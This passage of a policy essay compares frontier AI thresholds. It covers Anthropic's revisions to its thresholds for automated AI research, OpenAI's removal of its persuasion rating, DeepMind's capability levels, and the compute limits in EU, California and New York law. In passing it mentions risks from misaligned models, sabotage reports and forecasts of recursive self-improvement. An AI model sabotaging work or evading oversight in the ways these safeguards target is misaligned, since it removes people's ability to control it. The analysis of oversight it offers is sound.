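Anthropic had considered the same question in its August risk report. In the public version, it wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

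A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is correct for 1.97, but "about 2" would have given readers a better idea of how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

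*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two amendments to Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its planned sale of shares to the public. In the first, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, instead of on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

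Zinner points out that the two documents are compatible, because one describes a single model and the other the company's future research. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to decide on either ground, since the threshold applies if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling. Version 2.0 had already included "projected" growth. Acting on expectations gives a company time to prepare before the danger arrives, but it also makes the threshold depend on the company's forecast about itself, which outsiders cannot easily check.

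Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra estimates that AI must multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to keep progress at twice the old rate, because researchers have used up many of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, of twelvefold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such forecasts start from the estimate that progress is running at twice the old rate, so they would be considerably less dramatic if the right figure were 1.4 times.

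The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop states from stealing a model, in response to dramatic acceleration. Version 3.4 makes comparable security a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic instead promises measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. That condition would be hard to meet, since Anthropic's public models were almost level with OpenAI's in September.

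### OpenAI and the missing persuasion rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The persuasion category covered a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, saying it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and other policies. The new version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

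When OpenAI stopped rating models on persuasion, a public forecasting question about that category was still open and could no longer be answered. It did not resolve "no", because a model might have reached the higher level if the ratings had continued. The question's author could not substitute a study of how persuasive the models were, because forecasters had predicted OpenAI's rating under OpenAI's definition. Forecasters therefore received no credit or penalty for how well they had judged the technology.

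In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive AI but said it did not understand the ability well enough to set a threshold. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers a model that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm, so forecasters could not use it to resolve the old OpenAI question either.

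### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" as abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests for early warning signs and sets an alert below each level. It originally aimed to run these tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about six months, compared with 4.7 months for the fourfold increase in Anthropic's rule.

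All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, but the required speeds differ:

| Company and version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline rate | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (critical level) | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
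| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost |

If AI sped up model improvement at all three companies to 2.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would still be far from its critical level, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. A forecast that "a leading company will reach its threshold for automated AI research in 2026" could come true at one company and fail at another even if both progressed at the same rate. Google's October finding that its research as a whole had not accelerated significantly is also hard to compare with Anthropic's November announcement, because the two companies use different measures and thresholds.

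OpenAI's acceleration threshold uses the step from o1 to o3 as an example of one generation's improvement in models. Whether a later step is equally large depends on the scale used to measure capability. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year depends on the scale in the same way.

### Correcting a proxy or moving the line

Defenders of revising the thresholds can point to some that measured the wrong thing. The tasks in Anthropic's first policy were a crude stand-in for the ability to survive and spread without human control. By early 2026 models could do many tasks of that length, and keeping the old trigger might have directed effort to the wrong safeguards. Anthropic also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first called for firmer commitments to particular safeguards, but that position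 changed in the discussion because nobody yet knows which ones will work best. Without fixed rules, strong outside auditing would have to provide the discipline.

Critics see a pattern in the timing of these changes. A member of the organisation SaferAI called Version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than its predecessor, and the post's writer agreed that the threshold for AI research had become much higher. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded some employees with access to its models from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. In February 2026 it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, two weeks after saying that this threshold was becoming difficult to rule out. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but a company is most likely to notice a threshold's faults when it is about to cross that threshold, which is also when it benefits most from changing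 it.

The February change weakened safeguards less than its timing suggests. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security and to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It already had ASL-3 security and had begun publishing sabotage reports that served much the same purpose as the written case. The larger effect was that outsiders could no longer find out when the company thought its models could do an entry-level researcher's job.

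The November announcement also counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because Anthropic declared that it had met an important threshold while it was trying to sell shares, even though its public evidence was uncertain enough to support waiting. But it had already made the consequences of meeting the threshold less binding in Version 3.0. The company explained that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This argument about competition may be right, but it would justify weaker commitments even if the original threshold had measured the danger perfectly.

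A company that corrects a threshold can keep track of the old one by reporting results under both for a time. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online, so in November it could have said whether it also expected the 1,000-fold growth described in Version 2.2, and whether its models could by then automate an entry-level researcher's job. Outsiders cannot answer either question because they lack the company's internal test scores and its records of how it uses its models.

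## The most advanced models as a legal category

Companies cannot change a threshold set by law when a new model comes close to it, as they can with their own thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". These developers must evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act uses a comparison with other models, a fixed amount of training computation and a list of criteria for individual decisions to determine which models the duties cover.

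*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It specifies no test or margin for this comparison. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each led one version of the Epoch index, and it is unclear whether a model a few points behind both would "match" them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before release, so a stronger model still at that stage apparently doesn't raise the threshold.

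The European Commission's *Article 51* contains the fixed test. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an approximate formula for many language models:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. By the same formula, Chinchilla used about a seventeenth of the threshold computation.

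The Commission can also designate an individual model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the Act's list of criteria, begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the computation and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

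### One model, three years apart

Suppose a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and releases it in August 2025. It scores 148 on the Epoch index, when GPT-5 leads with 150. The developer is still selling it unchanged in October 2028. If the trend of 13 points a year continues, the best model will then score about 190.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the most advanced models | Yes (148 against 150) | No (148 against about 190) |
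| More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| More than $10^{26}$ FLOP, if the Commission raised the figure | No | No |

Under the definition, the model is no longer at the frontier, although it has not changed. This is deliberate, since the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. The presumption, however, still applies in 2028 and will apply until someone amends the figure.

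Which result is better depends on the danger. A 2025 model that could help someone make a weapon can give the same help in 2028. But a person who can use a much better model gains little from the older one, and a regulator with limited staff may prefer to focus on abilities nobody has dealt with before. The Act leans towards focusing on new abilities, because it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

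Neither test tracks a fixed level of ability. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a developer in 2028 could match the 2025 model with about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The new model would be below the compute threshold and far behind the frontier, so the Act would leave it out of the category unless the Commission decided that it had an equivalent impact, for instance because it had many users. The presumption would still cover the older model, even though both have the same ability.

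### Leaving the category

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in that notification that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Promised safety measures are not grounds for an exception. The invented model would probably not have qualified for an exception in 2025, because it was only two points behind the leader.

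The Act provides for a later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model individually. The developer can then apply after six months, with new reasons. If a model entered the category through its training computation, its developer could argue in 2028 that it no longer meets the definition, but neither the Act nor the guidelines sets out a procedure for this. The guidelines are also not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

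An old classification can carry over to new models. If another company modifies the 2025 model using more than a third of the original computation (a third is $10^{25}$ FLOP in this case), the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model and presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. That presumption would rest partly on a comparison from three years earlier.

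The procedure also relies on forecasts. Developers have to estimate their computation before the main training run, so the evidence they send with a notification can include predicted benchmark scores. The Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". If a developer predicts a score of 165 when the leading model has 164, its model looks like a frontier model. By the time the model is released eight months later, the leading score may be 173. The forecast of 165 could be accurate and still have placed the model in a category whose definition it no longer met on release.

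### Which way to move the number

The Commission can change the compute figure through a delegated act, a rule it issues under powers in the original law. The Act requires it to do so when necessary for the figure to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

These developments can justify moving the figure in either direction. If the aim is to keep covering the same level of ability, the figure should fall as algorithms improve. If the aim is to cover only the frontier, it should rise as the largest training runs grow. At Anthropic's estimated rates for algorithms and training runs (2.8-fold and 4.2-fold a year), the figure after three years would be:

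| Aim | Calculation | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability | $10^{25} / 2.8^3$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Same position relative to the largest runs | $10^{25} \times 4.2^3$ | $7.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,600. The lower one is not far above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the threshold at which the guidelines start to treat a language model as general-purpose.

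Governments have mostly pushed for a higher compute threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

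The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this part. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new banned uses and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the main changes. The European Commission's text of 27 July marks amended passages, and none are in the articles on classification and reassessment. The threshold was therefore still $10^{25}$ when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

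### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The law does not compare a model with others, so the invented 2025 model would never have counted as a frontier model in California, even when it was nearly the most capable in the world.

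New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but required the computation to have cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a revenue test of $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
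|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$, costing over $100 million |
| Comparison with other models | Yes | No | No |
| Way to update the figure | Delegated act by the Commission | Yearly recommendations from a state department, then a new law | New law |

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the legal definition so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. As in the EU, the legal test is fixed, but the goal for revising it is relative to the current frontier. The department can only advise, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature changes it.

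### How many models each figure covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models will exceed each figure. The paper projects the total computation available for AI, then divides the training share among models of different sizes according to trends from 2017 to 2023. It gives these 90% intervals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
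| $10^{25}$ FLOP (EU) | 103 to 306 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP (California and New York) | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above any fixed threshold of training computation grows at an accelerating rate. According to the paper, its central estimates are probably too low because the database behind them covers only notable models. The estimates could instead be too high if developers shift computation from training to everyday use faster than past trends suggest.

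Even the low end of the EU range is hard to reconcile with the words "most advanced", since a hundred models cannot all be near the top in any useful sense. A forecast of "the number of frontier models under EU law in 2028" also depends on where the Commission sets the threshold. Raising it to $10^{26}$ would roughly halve the expected number even if the models stayed the same, so a forecast of 200 could be wrong for that reason alone.

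### What training computation leaves out

Better algorithms weaken the link between computation and ability over time, but some methods also weaken it among models built at the same time. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with much less computation. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data toward the small model's total, even if the developer later discards some of that data, but it doesn't count the computation that trained the larger model.

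Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nine times the EU figure. The developer then uses it to generate a trillion tokens, which takes another $10^{24}$ FLOP at roughly two operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include this text takes $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Even counting the computation used to generate the text, the smaller model's total is $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the EU figure, however much it has learned from the larger one. The June 2025 version of New York's act addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

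A model's training total also excludes the computation it uses to answer questions, however long it reasons about a problem. In August 2026, traders treated two settings of the same Claude model as competitors for first place, but both settings have the same training computation and legal status. The EU rules do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, because they treat a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

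### The case for computation

The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy, but favours it because it combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know the number early, since they have to reserve the hardware before training starts. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and some abilities become clear only after release, so a law based on benchmark scores would usually apply too late to affect how a developer trains and protects a new model. It would also need a new benchmark whenever models saturated the old one, whereas operations can be counted the same way every year.

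California's lawmakers had similar reasons. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training computation meets the first two conditions well but is harder for outsiders to verify, since developers of closed models now rarely publish it, as Costa's audit found. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November asking the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their computation.

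The European Commission also accepts compute estimates within 30% of the reported value, so a developer that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith may have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ and passed the threshold. This matters only for models close to the threshold, and it adds much less uncertainty than the dispute over what a point on a capability index means.

Training compute is therefore better for deciding which developers must notify the Commission than for deciding which models are the most advanced. The AI Act already allows compute and capability to be used separately in this way, because a developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about capability and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Both require an accepted way to compare a model with the most advanced ones. The Act leaves the Commission to specify the benchmarks for that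 comparison, and it will have to replace them as models approach the maximum scores.
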